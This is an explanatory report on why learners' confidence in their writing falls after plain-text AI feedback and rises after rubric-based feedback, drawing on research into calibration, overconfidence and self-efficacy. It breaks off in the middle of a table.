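# Why confidence can fall after plain-text AI feedback and rise after structured feedback

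## Confidence, skill and feedback: the terms and how they are measured

Feedback meant to help a learner improve can also leave them less sure of their ability, and its form seems to matter. In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), people revised essays with help from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Confidence in some skills fell among those who got a score and a short comment, and rose among those who got an interactive table of criteria. Whether such a fall is bad depends on how good the writers were to begin with, since someone who overrates their own writing may benefit from a slightly lower opinion of it.

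### Two ways to give the same feedback

Suppose a student hands in this paragraph, invented for the purpose:

> School should start at ten. Students are tired in the morning, and tired students learn less. My brother falls asleep in his first class almost every day. The buses are often late too. For these reasons a later start would be better for everyone.

Plain-text feedback is an evaluation in running prose, with or without an overall score. A language model might return:

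> 60/100. Your position is clear, and the example of your brother makes it vivid. The argument needs more development, and the ideas could connect better.

This follows the instructions Bai and colleagues gave their model, which were to give a score out of 100 and write two or three sentences on the greatest strength and the one or two most serious weaknesses.

Structured feedback divides the evaluation into named criteria, levels or steps that the learner can inspect or act on one at a time. A common tool is the rubric, a table that lists the criteria and describes each level of quality. Here is the same paragraph under the four criteria that Bai and colleagues used for essays. The weights and comments are invented.

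| Criterion (weight) | Level, out of 4 | Reason | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (40%) | 2 | One reason has support; the point about buses has none | Each reason comes with an explanation or an example |
| Organization (20%) | 2 | The buses interrupt the argument about sleep | Related points stand together, with links between them |
| Vocabulary (20%) | 3 | Accurate but plain | A wider and more exact choice of words |
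| Language use (20%) | 3 | Correct, mostly simple sentences | Longer constructions, still correct |

The overall score is the sum of each level multiplied by its weight, divided by the number of levels: (40 × 2 + 20 × 2 + 20 × 3 + 20 × 3) / 4 = 60. The verdict is the same as before, but the student can now see from the table that one more level in content would add ten points, and one more in vocabulary five. A student with only the prose has to guess how much "more development" is worth, and cannot tell whether the vocabulary was fine or just not mentioned.

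Prose can mention criteria too, and the plain-text comments in the 2026 experiment were supposed to do so. They count as plain text because the learner cannot separate them into parts. The table is also much longer than the prose. Structured feedback usually contains more guidance than a short comment, so an experiment that compares the two often changes the amount of help as well as its form. A rubric is not obviously comforting either, since in this case the student receives two low grades instead of the one middling grade in the prose.

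### Confidence, self-efficacy and unaided skill

In this report, confidence means a person's own rating of how well they can do a task or how well they have done it. *Calibration Research* (Bol and Hacker, 2012), a survey of work on how well people judge their own performance, reports that these judgments are typically more accurate after a task than before it, probably because by then the person has seen what the task involves. Some of the change in confidence over a session may therefore come from doing the task rather than from the feedback.

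Self-efficacy, a concept closely related to confidence, is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular kind of task. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term. Self-efficacy concerns future performance on a class of tasks, whereas a confidence rating may concern one finished answer. Researchers usually measure it by averaging a person's replies to several statements on the same theme, such as "I can find the weakest paragraph in my own draft" and "I can reorder an argument so that it is easier to follow". The average is steadier than a single reply because people can misread a question or answer it carelessly.

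Unaided skill, which is distinct from both of these, means performance on the task without AI help. It must be measured separately because the quality of assisted work is a poor guide to it. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, points out that two people can produce identical work with a model's help and still differ greatly in how well they understand it, and so in how well they could catch its errors or manage alone. An essay revised with a language model reflects both the writer and the model. To measure the writer's own skill, Bai and colleagues had each participant revise one essay without AI before the main task and another without AI afterwards, and compared how much each revision improved the text.

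Reports of confidence can be ambiguous in the same way. Unless the question specifies whether the tool is available, someone who says they feel confident about revising may mean that they can revise well on their own or only with the tool.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence means confidence higher than performance justifies, and underconfidence is the reverse. That definition hides some variety. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had used the one word for three different errors:

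- Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did. A student believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz and in fact got three.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people. A student guesses that hers was the best score in the class when half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers ask for, say, the length of the Nile as a range that the person is 90% sure contains the answer. Such ranges turn out to contain it less than half the time.

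These forms of overconfidence do not rise and fall together, which suggests they are not all symptoms of one conceited temperament. People tend to overestimate their own scores on hard tasks yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores and believe they did better than others.

Moore and Healy explain the reversal without any appeal to vanity. After a quiz, a person has only a rough feeling for how it went, so a sensible estimate mixes that feeling with what they expected beforehand:

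estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × felt score

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the feeling is less reliable. For example, a student might expect 5 out of 10, find the quiz very hard, and score 2. Her feeling is also about 2. If w is one third, she estimates her score at 3. She knows even less about her classmates' scores, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5, perhaps at 4. She has overestimated her own score and placed herself below average, without reasoning badly.

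A mark of 60 with no class average can correct a writer who expected 80, but it gives hardly any information about how that writer compares with others. Answers to a general question about confidence as a writer may well depend on both how well people think they write and how they think they compare with others.

Researchers usually measure overconfidence by asking how sure a person is that a particular answer is right. This method also blends two of the errors, because excessive certainty about one answer is both overestimation and overprecision. Moore and Healy reduced the overlap by asking people how many of the ten answers they got right.

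### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual performance. Suppose Ana answers ten questions, says she is 80% sure of each answer, and gets six right. Her average confidence is 80% and her accuracy is 60%, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Ben answers the same questions and also gets six right. He is 90% sure of each of those six and 65% sure of each of the four he gets wrong. His average confidence is (6 × 90 + 4 × 65) / 10 = 80%, so he too is overconfident by 20 points. But Ben's confidence is much more useful than Ana's, because he can find all four mistakes by rechecking the answers he was less sure of. Ana can't tell from her confidence which answers to recheck.

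Ben shows discrimination, which means being more confident when right than when wrong, whatever the average level of confidence. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (Double, 2025) describes several measures of discrimination. One simple measure is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. Ana scores 0 on this measure and Ben scores 25.

A student can also be well calibrated but discriminate poorly. Bol and Hacker describe a student who correctly predicts that he will get 85% of a test right, but is sure of the items he gets wrong and doubtful about those he gets right. His calibration is perfect on average, but his discrimination may be no better than chance, and he will study the wrong things when he revises.

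The Brier score reflects both properties in a single number. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all the answers, so lower is better. Ana's six right answers contribute 0.04 each and her four wrong ones 0.64 each, which averages to 0.28. Ben's right answers contribute 0.01 each and his wrong ones about 0.42 each, which averages to 0.175. The score is convenient, but it doesn't show which of the two properties changed, and people judging feedback often need to know that.

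Suppose Ana is 80% confident in every answer but gets only 60% right. If a discouraging comment lowers her confidence to 60%, she is no longer overconfident, but she still cannot tell her good answers from her bad ones. The gap would also have closed if she had stayed 80% confident and learned enough to get 80% right. A fall in overconfidence can therefore reflect lower confidence or greater skill, and a teacher would much prefer greater skill.

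Researchers can check calibration at each confidence level as well as on average if they have enough answers, but ten are too few. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) applies the same test to people and AI systems: about 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence should be correct.

### The limits of rating scales

This arithmetic works because confidence and performance are in the same unit. Many studies of learning instead measure how far people agree with statements about themselves. Bai and colleagues used a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree) to measure confidence in writing, reviewing, revising and using rubrics.

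If a writer's agreement with "I am confident in revising" drops from +2 to +1, and the essay she revises on her own earns 60 out of 100, subtracting 60 from +1 is meaningless because the numbers are on different scales. Converting +1 to 67 marks because it lies two thirds of the way from −3 to +3 would not solve this, since the writer never said she expected 67 marks. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment that produced it, whereas anyone can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the person is right.

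The drop from +2 to +1 could therefore have quite different explanations. She may have expected a mark of 80 before and expect 65 now, in which case her judgment has improved. She may have correctly expected 60 before and expect 45 now, in which case the feedback has made her judgment worse. Or she may expect the same mark as before, but have learned how much good revision involves and become stricter about when to call herself "confident". Her questionnaire answers would be the same in each case, and a rise on the same scale would be just as ambiguous.

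A single self-rating can't measure discrimination either. Fleming and Lau note that if someone rates their memory once, on a scale from 1 to 10, and then does badly on a memory test, the mismatch could come from reluctance to give a low rating or from being unaware of their own lapses. Telling these explanations apart requires many judgments, each paired with a result.

Double asked 179 participants how well they know themselves, using an eight-item questionnaire with statements such as "I know when I am performing well". The participants also judged repeatedly which of two boxes held more dots and rated their confidence each time, and 87 of them did the same for a set of reasoning puzzles. On many of the measures, people who claimed better self-monitoring were worse at it, tending to be more confident and to perform less well. The result may not fully apply to essays, which are very different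 from these tasks, but it is a good reason to measure self-knowledge rather than rely on self-reports.

Agree/disagree ratings are still useful for comparing groups. If researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of feedback and ask everyone the same question, a difference between the groups is evidence that the feedback affected how confident people say they are. To find out whether it also affected calibration, researchers would need to ask people to predict their score on the test's own scale, such as the mark out of 100 that a revision will get. A writer who predicts 75 and receives 60 is overconfident by 15 marks. If the same writer predicts 66 next time and receives 63, the gap has shrunk to 3.

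## Two explanations of the fall: corrected overconfidence or discouragement

In Bai and colleagues' study, the writers who got plain-text feedback became less confident about revising, yet they revised better on their own at the end of the session than at the start. Perhaps they had overrated themselves and the scores gave them a more accurate view of their ability. Or the feedback may have discouraged them and made them doubt an ability they really had. The difference matters because a teacher would want to keep feedback that corrects overconfidence but change feedback that discourages people.

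### Why the fall could be a correction

Few people get a score for how well they revise. The participants were university students, so teachers had presumably marked their essays for years, but a mark reflects the finished essay and seldom what the writer did to improve it. Bai and colleagues gave the participants existing essays that stood at about 60 out of 100, so the opening score did not measure their own writing. Any correction of overconfidence had to come from the scores that followed their revisions, which for many may have been the first outside check on how well they revise.

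Suppose a writer revises an essay and expects the new version to earn 80. The model gives it 60. She has no good reason to throw out her own opinion or to ignore the model's, so she should settle somewhere in between:

new estimate = old estimate + t × (score − old estimate)

Here t is her trust in the score, from 0 (she ignores it) to 1 (she accepts it completely). This is Moore and Healy's weighted average again, with an outside score replacing a person's own feeling about how they did.

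The right value of t depends on how far off her guesses and the model's scores usually are. If both typically miss by 10 marks, they deserve equal weight, so t is one half and she ends at 70. If the model's scores typically miss by only 5 marks, t is 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8 and she ends at 64. If the model's scores miss by 20, t is 0.2 and she ends at 76.

In practice people may adjust less than they should. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes experiments in which Mannes and Moore had people guess the local high temperature on randomly chosen days. In some rounds a guess that was too high still won lottery tickets, so people had reason to aim high. They did, but not by enough, as though they thought their guesses were closer to the truth than they were. A writer with the same habit would put too much weight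 on her own 80 and might lower it only to 75 when the evidence warranted 70.

Under the formula, confidence can rise as well as fall. Someone who expected 50, received 60 and gave the score half the weight would move up to 55. So if correction alone explains the fall, the group's members must have expected, on average, higher scores than they got. Bai and colleagues did not ask the writers what scores they expected, so nobody knows whether the plain-text group had expected more.

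Sensible updating can also mislead a writer if the score is wrong. If the revised essay deserved 75, the writer who moved from 80 to 70 has gone from overestimating it by five marks to underestimating it by five. But the writers in this experiment had some reason to trust the scores, which agreed fairly well with two English tutors' marks.

The writers may have overrated themselves. Some of the best evidence that a little experience makes people overconfident comes from *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018). In four of its six studies, people learned to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. The symptoms made a disease more or less likely but not certain, so no rule worked every time. Participants found out after each case whether their diagnosis was right.

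Participants began with modest confidence and similarly modest accuracy. After only a few cases, their confidence rose well above their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning attributed this "beginner's bubble" to theories people had hastily formed from those cases. Later cases contradicted the theories, and confidence levelled off while accuracy slowly improved. Confidence then began to rise again. The other two studies found a similar pattern across adulthood. People's ratings of their own financial literacy jumped in young adulthood and then flattened until late in life, while their knowledge grew slowly and steadily.

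Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, also found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more knowledge they did not have than students from a comparison class did. *The psychology of being a beginner*, a review of this literature, concludes that learning can produce overconfidence. University students who write fairly often and have picked up a few loose rules about what makes a good essay could well be overconfident for the same reason.

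However, the zombie studies fit the correction account less well than they first appear to. Beginners started out with modest confidence, so the results don't support the idea that people overrate a skill simply because nobody has tested it. Feedback didn't prevent the bubble either, since confidence rose sharply even though participants were told whether each diagnosis was right. Hot Air's *Skeptics say do your own research. It's not that simple* (2022), a repost of an essay that Dunning co-wrote, adds that the rise followed a handful of correct diagnoses and that confidence levelled off only as mistakes accumulated. *Linking confidence biases to reinforcement-learning processes* (2023) notes that people also remain overconfident in simple economic tasks, even though they see the outcome of every choice.

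It seems that information about performance does not reliably lower people's confidence. Early successes raise it, and a run of errors holds it in place. Among the would-be doctors, confidence levelled off after errors but did not drop sharply. If scores on a few revisions really lowered confidence within an hour, that would be a stronger correction than those studies found.

The 2026 experiment provides another objection to the overconfidence explanation. If an outside score corrects overconfidence, a detailed evaluation should do so at least as well. But Bai and colleagues report that confidence fell only in the plain-text group, not in the two groups that saw a rubric with a score for each criterion. One of those groups had the interactive rubric, and the other had a read-only version that did not explain its scores.

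Defenders of the correction explanation can reply that the rubric groups also received a way to improve. The rubrics described the next level up, which gave writers a goal, and the interactive rubric also offered example revisions. A writer might think less of her current draft but more of her ability to improve it, and her answer to "am I confident in revising?" would reflect the combined effect. Something like this happens in good teaching. Science News Explores' *Knowing what you don't know can help your grades improve* reports that 37% of students were failing introductory chemistry at the University of Utah when the chemist Charles Atwood arrived. Showing students exactly what they did not know, and how to tackle it, raised the lowest grades by 10 percent.

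The reply is reasonable but has two weaknesses. First, the plain-text writers could also get suggestions by asking in a chat box, just as the read-only rubric group had to, so the difference in help was smaller than that between having "a way to improve" and having none. Second, if learning can cancel out correction, the correction account is compatible with a fall in confidence, a rise, or no change.

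### Why the fall could be discouragement

The case for discouragement starts from Albert Bandura's account of what shapes self-efficacy, the belief that one can do a task. *Supporting Self-Efficacy* (Usher, 2023) lists his four sources: doing the task oneself, watching others do it, what other people say about one's ability, and bodily and emotional states such as tension or calm. *Self-efficacy* (Bandura, 1994) identifies a person's own experience as the most powerful source. Success builds a strong belief in one's ability, and failure undermines it.

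Success at revising is hard to see. A writer who has moved two paragraphs and cut a third has only a sense that the essay now reads better. A score on the screen gives her a way to measure progress. If it stays at 60 after ten minutes of work, she has failed as far as she can tell. Other sources of self-efficacy may then lower her confidence further, since a comment that dwells on weaknesses is discouraging and making no progress is frustrating.

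Two of the writers who received plain-text feedback in the study by Bai and colleagues complained that their scores barely moved. But the plain-text group's essays gained about 16 points on average, so most of the group probably saw their scores rise at some point. A writer can still make several fruitless attempts before gaining that much, and the number of these attempts may affect how she remembers the session.

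In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) propose a theory of how even accurate feedback can do harm, prompted by mixed evidence on its effects. According to a review by the Center for Evidence-Based Management, their meta-analysis covered 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants, and feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average performer past about 66% of the people who got no feedback. Yet in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback made performance worse.

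In a shorter article, Kluger and DeNisi explain the motivational part of the theory. A person compares the feedback with some standard, such as the grade she hoped for, and wants to close any gap between them. The obvious way is to work harder, but she can also lower the standard, decide that the feedback is worthless, or abandon the goal.

Which of these she chooses depends partly on what she focuses on. Kluger and DeNisi distinguish three levels of attention. At the lowest, people focus on the details of how to do the task. At the middle level, they focus on the task as a whole and how much effort to give it. At the highest, they focus on themselves, and think about what the result means about their ability or how they look to others. Feedback becomes less effective as attention moves up toward the self.

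A comment such as "60/100, the ideas could connect better" might turn writers' attention from the essay to their own ability. The comment does not identify a sentence to change, so the grade is its most definite part, and a grade can make writers wonder whether they are any good. A low level for organization, next to a description of better organization, is more likely to send them back to the text. Bandura (1982), in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, describes a similar process in people who doubt themselves. They shift their attention from how best to proceed to their own failings, and the resulting stress makes them perform worse.

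This is hard to apply to the writers for two reasons. First, the meta-analysis concerned performance, and performance and confidence can fall independently. Second, the plain-text group's unaided revising improved, though by less than that of the group with the interactive rubric. If the scores turned the writers' attention to themselves, the distraction did not stop them learning.

### Other studies of writing with a language model

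*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether gentler feedback protects confidence. In the study, 137 people wrote a 250-word cover letter for a social media marketing job. A few days later, each person received a critique and revised the letter. GPT-4 had written the critiques, with instructions to be strict and use a harsh tone, but the participants did not know this until the end.

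For about half of the participants, the critique ended with a 50-word positive summary in which the same model recast its criticisms as opportunities. In one summary, the model called a letter "a promising foundation" after criticizing nearly all of it. Each participant also saw a score of 4 out of 5 or 2 out of 5 "among all candidates", which the researchers had assigned at random, regardless of the letter's quality.

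Self-efficacy, which the researchers measured by averaging responses to nine statements about writing such letters, fell in all four groups. Neither the summary nor the score significantly affected the size of the fall. Simple belief updating does not easily explain this, because people who saw a 2 should have lowered their opinion of themselves more than people who saw a 4. Perhaps those who saw a 4 did not believe it because the comments underneath were harsh. The score was also a ranking against other candidates, whereas the nine statements were about a person's own ability.

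The results don't support the discouragement explanation any better. As the summary's designers had hoped, people who got it rated the feedback as more positive (4.7 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt more competent while revising (5.0 against 4.4), but their self-efficacy still fell. People with the low score also changed their letters more than people with the high score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bad mark makes people give up, though two raters found no difference in quality between the groups.

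There are two reasons to be cautious about the fall. Yang and colleagues describe it as a trend, and because every participant got a harsh critique, some of it may have come from the task or from the days between the two questionnaires. The example critique they print was divided under four headings: writing style, professional standing, work experience, and key accomplishments. If the other critiques had the same layout, then sorting criticism into named categories was not enough to protect people's self-efficacy.

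Self-efficacy can also fall when nobody evaluates the writer at all. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, ran a pilot study with 13 Korean undergraduates. Each wrote two short argumentative essays and, after each one, rated their writing on a scale from 0 to 100. The students differed in what they could use ChatGPT for:

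| Help from ChatGPT | Students | Average change from first essay to second |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 5 | −5.7 |
| Ideas only | 2 | +11.1 |
| Ideas and sentences | 4 | +0.5 |
| None | 2 | +1.3 |

All five students with sentence-level help rated themselves lower the second time. If rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen about 3% of the time, and with four groups, a striking pattern is more likely to appear somewhere by chance. The evidence for a gain in the ideas group is even weaker. Given the reported average and spread, one of its two students must have gained about 23 points while the other hardly changed. Song and colleagues offer the study as groundwork for a larger one, and a study of 13 people can't support much more than that.

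In the pilot, the researchers told ChatGPT to leave out evaluation and encouragement. The students in the sentence group got no score, and most of them finished a draft before submitting all of it for improvement. Song and colleagues suggest that the students thought less of themselves after comparing their own sentences with the polished versions.

Comparison with the AI's own work is a third mechanism that does not fit neatly under either correction or discouragement. A student who writes at a level of 60 and sees a model produce work worth 90 learns something about the model but very little about whether her own work is worth 60. She may still feel worse about her work after the comparison.

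Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, followed self-efficacy more closely and in many more people. They gave 302 native English speakers 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay, with the language model GPT-4.1 available in a chat window. Before each new message, the writers rated from 1 to 7 their confidence that they could complete the task alone. On average, the rating fell by 0.115 points per turn, or roughly half a point over a typical session of four or five turns. Their trust in the model rose at about the same rate.

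Most people (57%) stayed close to their starting confidence, while 27.5% ended at least two points lower, 10.9% dropped by two points or more and then recovered, and only 4% ended at least two points higher. The scale partly explains why falls outnumbered rises. Each of the three largest groups started at about 6 on average, and a writer who starts at 6 can't rise by two points on a scale that stops at 7. The starting question also asked about academic writing in general, while the later ones asked about the current essay, so part of the drop may reflect a hard essay topic. No group wrote without the model, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the model caused.

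The requests people made are more informative. Writers whose self-efficacy declined asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose self-efficacy stayed steady. Writers whose self-efficacy recovered asked it to review their text more often than those whose self-efficacy declined. The type of request may have affected writers' confidence, but cause and effect could easily run the other way, because someone who has lost heart is more likely to hand over the editing. Park and colleagues allow for both possibilities.

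Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, offer a hypothesis about why handing over the work might do damage. They interviewed twelve students about using AI for messages such as emails to instructors. They suggest that a friendly reply makes a student a little more confident in her own writing if she wrote the email herself, but more confident in the model if the model wrote it. In Bandura's terms, the model's success does not count as her own. Ren and Cho did not measure anyone's confidence over time.

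Comparison and delegation could both have contributed to the fall in confidence in the 2026 experiment, since the writers who got plain-text feedback could ask the chat model to rewrite passages. But they can hardly explain the difference between the groups, because the interactive rubric also produced rewritten passages at the click of a button, and confidence rose most among the people who used it. If seeing a model's polished text were enough to lower confidence, theirs should have fallen at least as much.

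### Where the predictions differ

Correction and discouragement could both affect the same group, or even the same writer. They should still affect different people, and at different moments.

If the fall is a correction, people who expected much higher scores than they got should lose the most confidence, and people who expected lower scores than they got should gain some. If it is discouragement, people who were unsure of themselves to begin with should lose the most. Bandura writes that such people take a poor performance as a sign of poor aptitude, so a little failure is enough to make them lose faith in themselves. Schunk (1991), in *Self-efficacy and academic motivation*, adds that a failure may have little effect on someone whose sense of efficacy is already strong. A writer who is very sure of herself but overestimates her score should therefore lose much more confidence if the fall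 is a correction than if it is discouragement.

Park and colleagues come closest to a test. They found that writers whose confidence declined, recovered or stayed steady had all begun with about the same confidence. This does not support the idea that unsure writers are most at risk, but most of the writers began fairly confident, so there were few unsure ones to observe. Without a measure of unaided skill, we also cannot know which of the confident writers were overconfident.

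The timing of the fall could also help distinguish the two explanations. A correction should begin with the first score on a writer's own revision, because that is when the writer learns how well they did, while discouragement should build up over failed attempts. Bai and colleagues report only the overall change in confidence, so their results can't separate a drop after the first score from a slow decline. Collecting ratings after every score, like the turn-by-turn ratings in the study by Park and colleagues, could show which occurred.

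Both corrected overconfidence and discouragement can keep a writer's confidence low for a long time. A writer who has learned that her revisions earn 65 and not 80 has no reason to return to her old estimate the next day. Discouragement might lift by the next morning, or after one visible success, even an easy one that doesn't show how well she writes essays. But according to Bandura, people who doubt themselves are slow to recover after a setback, and a writer who starts to avoid revising will miss the successes that could restore her confidence.

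It may therefore be more useful to ask what restores confidence than how long the loss lasts. A writer whose overconfidence was corrected should need evidence that she has improved, such as a better score from a marker she trusts, while a discouraged writer might need only some sign of progress. In the study by Park and colleagues, 33 of the 116 writers in the declining and recovering groups had regained close to their starting confidence by the end of a 30-minute task. That seems quick for a considered change of opinion, although some may have had good reason to feel more confident as they saw their essays improve.

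Kluger and DeNisi concluded that feedback is likely to work very well when the task is familiar and the feedback directs attention to the gap between the work and the standard, including how fast the gap is closing, without drawing attention to the self. A model could give such feedback by adding "up 4 since your last draft" to the score. If discouragement causes the fall in confidence, this message should prevent most of it, provided that the writer's revisions really are improving the essay. The message should help less if the cause is corrected overconfidence, because a writer who expected 80 and sees 60, then 64, then 68 still has reason to think she expected too much, even though her work is improving.

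A flat score is harder to interpret because it may be accurate. If a revision changed nothing important, a writer who becomes less confident in her revising has learned something true about it. Researchers would need expert markers to identify revisions that did improve the essay, and then measure how writers' confidence changes when the score stays flat after those revisions.

People who underestimate their marks would best distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a writer expects 50 for her revised essay, gets 60, and gets 60 again after each of three revisions that expert markers judge to be improvements. Before and after the session, researchers ask her what mark her next revision will earn. Her answer should rise from 50 toward 60 if she is updating her beliefs, but stay at 50 or fall if the unchanged score has discouraged her.

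## The view that structured feedback raises confidence faster than skill

The rise in confidence after structured feedback may be the misleading result, rather than the fall after plain-text feedback that corrected overconfidence and discouragement are meant to explain. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, writers who used the interactive rubric became more confident about revising, perhaps by more than their skill justified. Their unaided revising did improve, so the concern is how much their confidence rose.

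Suppose a writer expects her next unaided revision to score 70, when it would actually score 65. After an hour with the rubric, she expects 85 and would score 75. Her skill has risen by 10 marks and her confidence by 15, so although she has improved, she now overestimates her score by 10 marks instead of 5. Nobody knows whether this happened to any of the writers, because their confidence was measured by ratings of agreement, which can't be compared with marks.

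### Why clear feedback might feel like learning

People can't observe their own learning directly, so they judge it from clues such as how easy the material was to take in. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier psychological research to describe an "illusion of fluency", in which students mistake an easy interaction for deep understanding.

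The student who argued that school should start at ten reads in the rubric that her sentence about buses interrupts her argument about sleep. The problem now seems so obvious that she feels she could have spotted it herself. In her next essay, nobody will point out a sentence like that, and she will have to find it among thirty others that all seemed fine when she wrote them. So far she has only practiced understanding a problem someone else has found, which is much easier than finding one.

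A writer who spends ten minutes on a transition between two paragraphs learns that she finds transitions hard. If she clicks a button and a good transition appears, she may not learn this. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition (2026)* reports a pattern across research on AI use in which quick, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that usually prompt people to check themselves, and novices are especially likely to accept the answers without checking.

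Writers may also take credit for the model's work. Essays revised with the interactive rubric gained about 31 points on the rubric score, compared with 16 in the plain-text group, and the interactive rubric could supply rewritten passages. If an essay rose from 60 to 85, 10 of the 25 points might come from the writer's own changes and 15 from passages she accepted, but the score would not separate them. Because she approved every suggested change, the whole improvement might feel like hers. Koch proposes that people who work with AI often judge themselves by the finished product this way, so their opinion of themselves rises about as much as the product improves, even if their understanding improves much less.

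Finally, a writer who knows what a top-level essay looks like may feel able to write one. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a clear standard can also show people how far they fall short of it. One participant in the read-only rubric group told Bai and colleagues that they had deliberately elaborated the essay's content to meet the standard but could not improve the vocabulary "because [that] was my limit". This writer understood the standard without assuming they could meet it.

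### When better-liked teaching does not teach more

The best-known evidence that the feeling of learning can mislead comes from a study of physics teaching that did not involve AI. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in a Harvard physics course to one of two classes on the same material. Some heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the problems, while others tried the problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. The students who tried the problems first did better on a test at the end of the class but rated their own learning lower. The researchers attributed the lower ratings partly to the extra effort, which students took as a sign that they were learning badly.

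Two recent experiments with AI feedback show similar gaps between what learners liked and what they learned. Both recruited American college students online and taught them the "multimedia principle", which holds that people learn better from words and pictures than from words alone. The students took a test, practiced on 13 tasks with feedback, and retook the test in the same session.

*LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from a language model, given to 110 students, with comments that educators had written in advance, given to 87 students. The model's feedback had separate parts for the verdict, the explanation and the advice, and came with the most relevant lecture slide and an optional audio narration. The educators' comments stayed the same each time a student resubmitted an answer.

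Students who got the model's feedback rated it as more specific (4.28 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), clearer and more motivating than students who got educators' feedback did, and they reported less mental effort (6.17 against 7.22 out of 10). But after adjusting for scores on the first test, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in learning. This fits the idea that easier feedback can please people without teaching them more, but it doesn't prove that the two groups learned the same amount. The model's group improved by 0.76 standard deviations and the educators' group by 0.54, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a small real advantage that a study of 197 people could not detect.

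Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a sharper conflict in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, which compared two kinds of feedback from the same language model in 199 students. Half received the feedback in layers. After a wrong answer, the model first offered encouragement and hints, and gave the correct answer with an explanation only if the student kept struggling. The other half got the answer and explanation immediately.

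| Average result | Layered | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final test, out of 20, adjusted for first test | 10.40 | 11.24 |
| How encouraging the feedback felt, out of 5 | 4.39 | 3.95 |
| How far it supported independence, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.32 |
| Mental effort, out of 9 | 6.84 | 6.17 |

The layered group felt more encouraged and more independent but learned less, so a teacher who chose between the two kinds of feedback by these ratings would have picked the less effective one. The independence rating is close to a measure of confidence because it covered whether students felt in control of their learning and able to finish tasks on their own after the feedback.

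Ease cannot explain this result, however, because the layered feedback took more effort. If it gave students a false sense of progress, the cause was more likely the encouragement. The two groups also saw different amounts of explanation. Students with immediate answers received an explanation even when they were right, while students in the layered group who answered correctly the first time got praise and some further advice. Layering may have hurt simply because students read fewer full explanations.

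Cao and colleagues suspect that trial and error is the reason. Students in the layered group submitted three or more answers on more of the tasks (2.1 tasks on average, against 1.5), and students who did this often scored lower on the final test. But students who find the material hard also need more attempts, so the attempts may not have caused the low scores. In the same analysis, students who felt more encouraged tended to score higher, so encouragement was not a bad sign in itself.

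Neither experiment measured confidence, and people can enjoy feedback without thinking better of themselves. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to teaching quality. Kobler and colleagues found that of ten recent papers testing language-model teaching systems on real students, nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of how much they had learned. In a separate set of conversations with ratings for each reply, they found that satisfaction did not track whether students were using the system in ways that teachers would want. The two experiments therefore support the worry that pleasant feedback doesn't necessarily teach more, but they don't show whether it makes people overconfident.

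### Confidence with the tool and confidence alone

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measured self-assessment more directly. In the study, 246 people tried to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT on the same screen, and they had to send it at least one message per problem. Before and after the session, they guessed how many problems they would solve with ChatGPT, how many they would solve without it, and how many ChatGPT would solve alone.

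| Problems solved out of 20 | Guess before | Guess after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Participant alone | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (an earlier sample of 3,543 people) |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

With ChatGPT's help, people solved about 3.5 more problems than the earlier sample had solved without it, and they overestimated their score by another 3.5. But their estimate of how they would do alone did not change, even after they had spent most of an hour producing better answers than they could have managed unaided. They did not take credit for the improvement, so the overestimate is not clear evidence that AI inflated their opinion of themselves.

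Much of their error seems to have come from overestimating ChatGPT. After the session, they believed it would have solved nearly 18 problems on its own, about four more than it did. (That average is a little too high, because the answers vary so much that some must be above 20, the highest possible score.) Someone who trusts ChatGPT that much and copies its answers will expect a high score, and many participants did copy them. Fernandes and colleagues judged from participants' descriptions that 59% relied heavily on the model without assessing its answers, and about three quarters of all messages were near copies of the questions.

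A second study with 452 people casts further doubt on whether AI itself caused the overestimate. This time the researchers ran their own comparison group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate guesses.

| Average out of 20 | Actual score | Guess afterwards | Overestimate |
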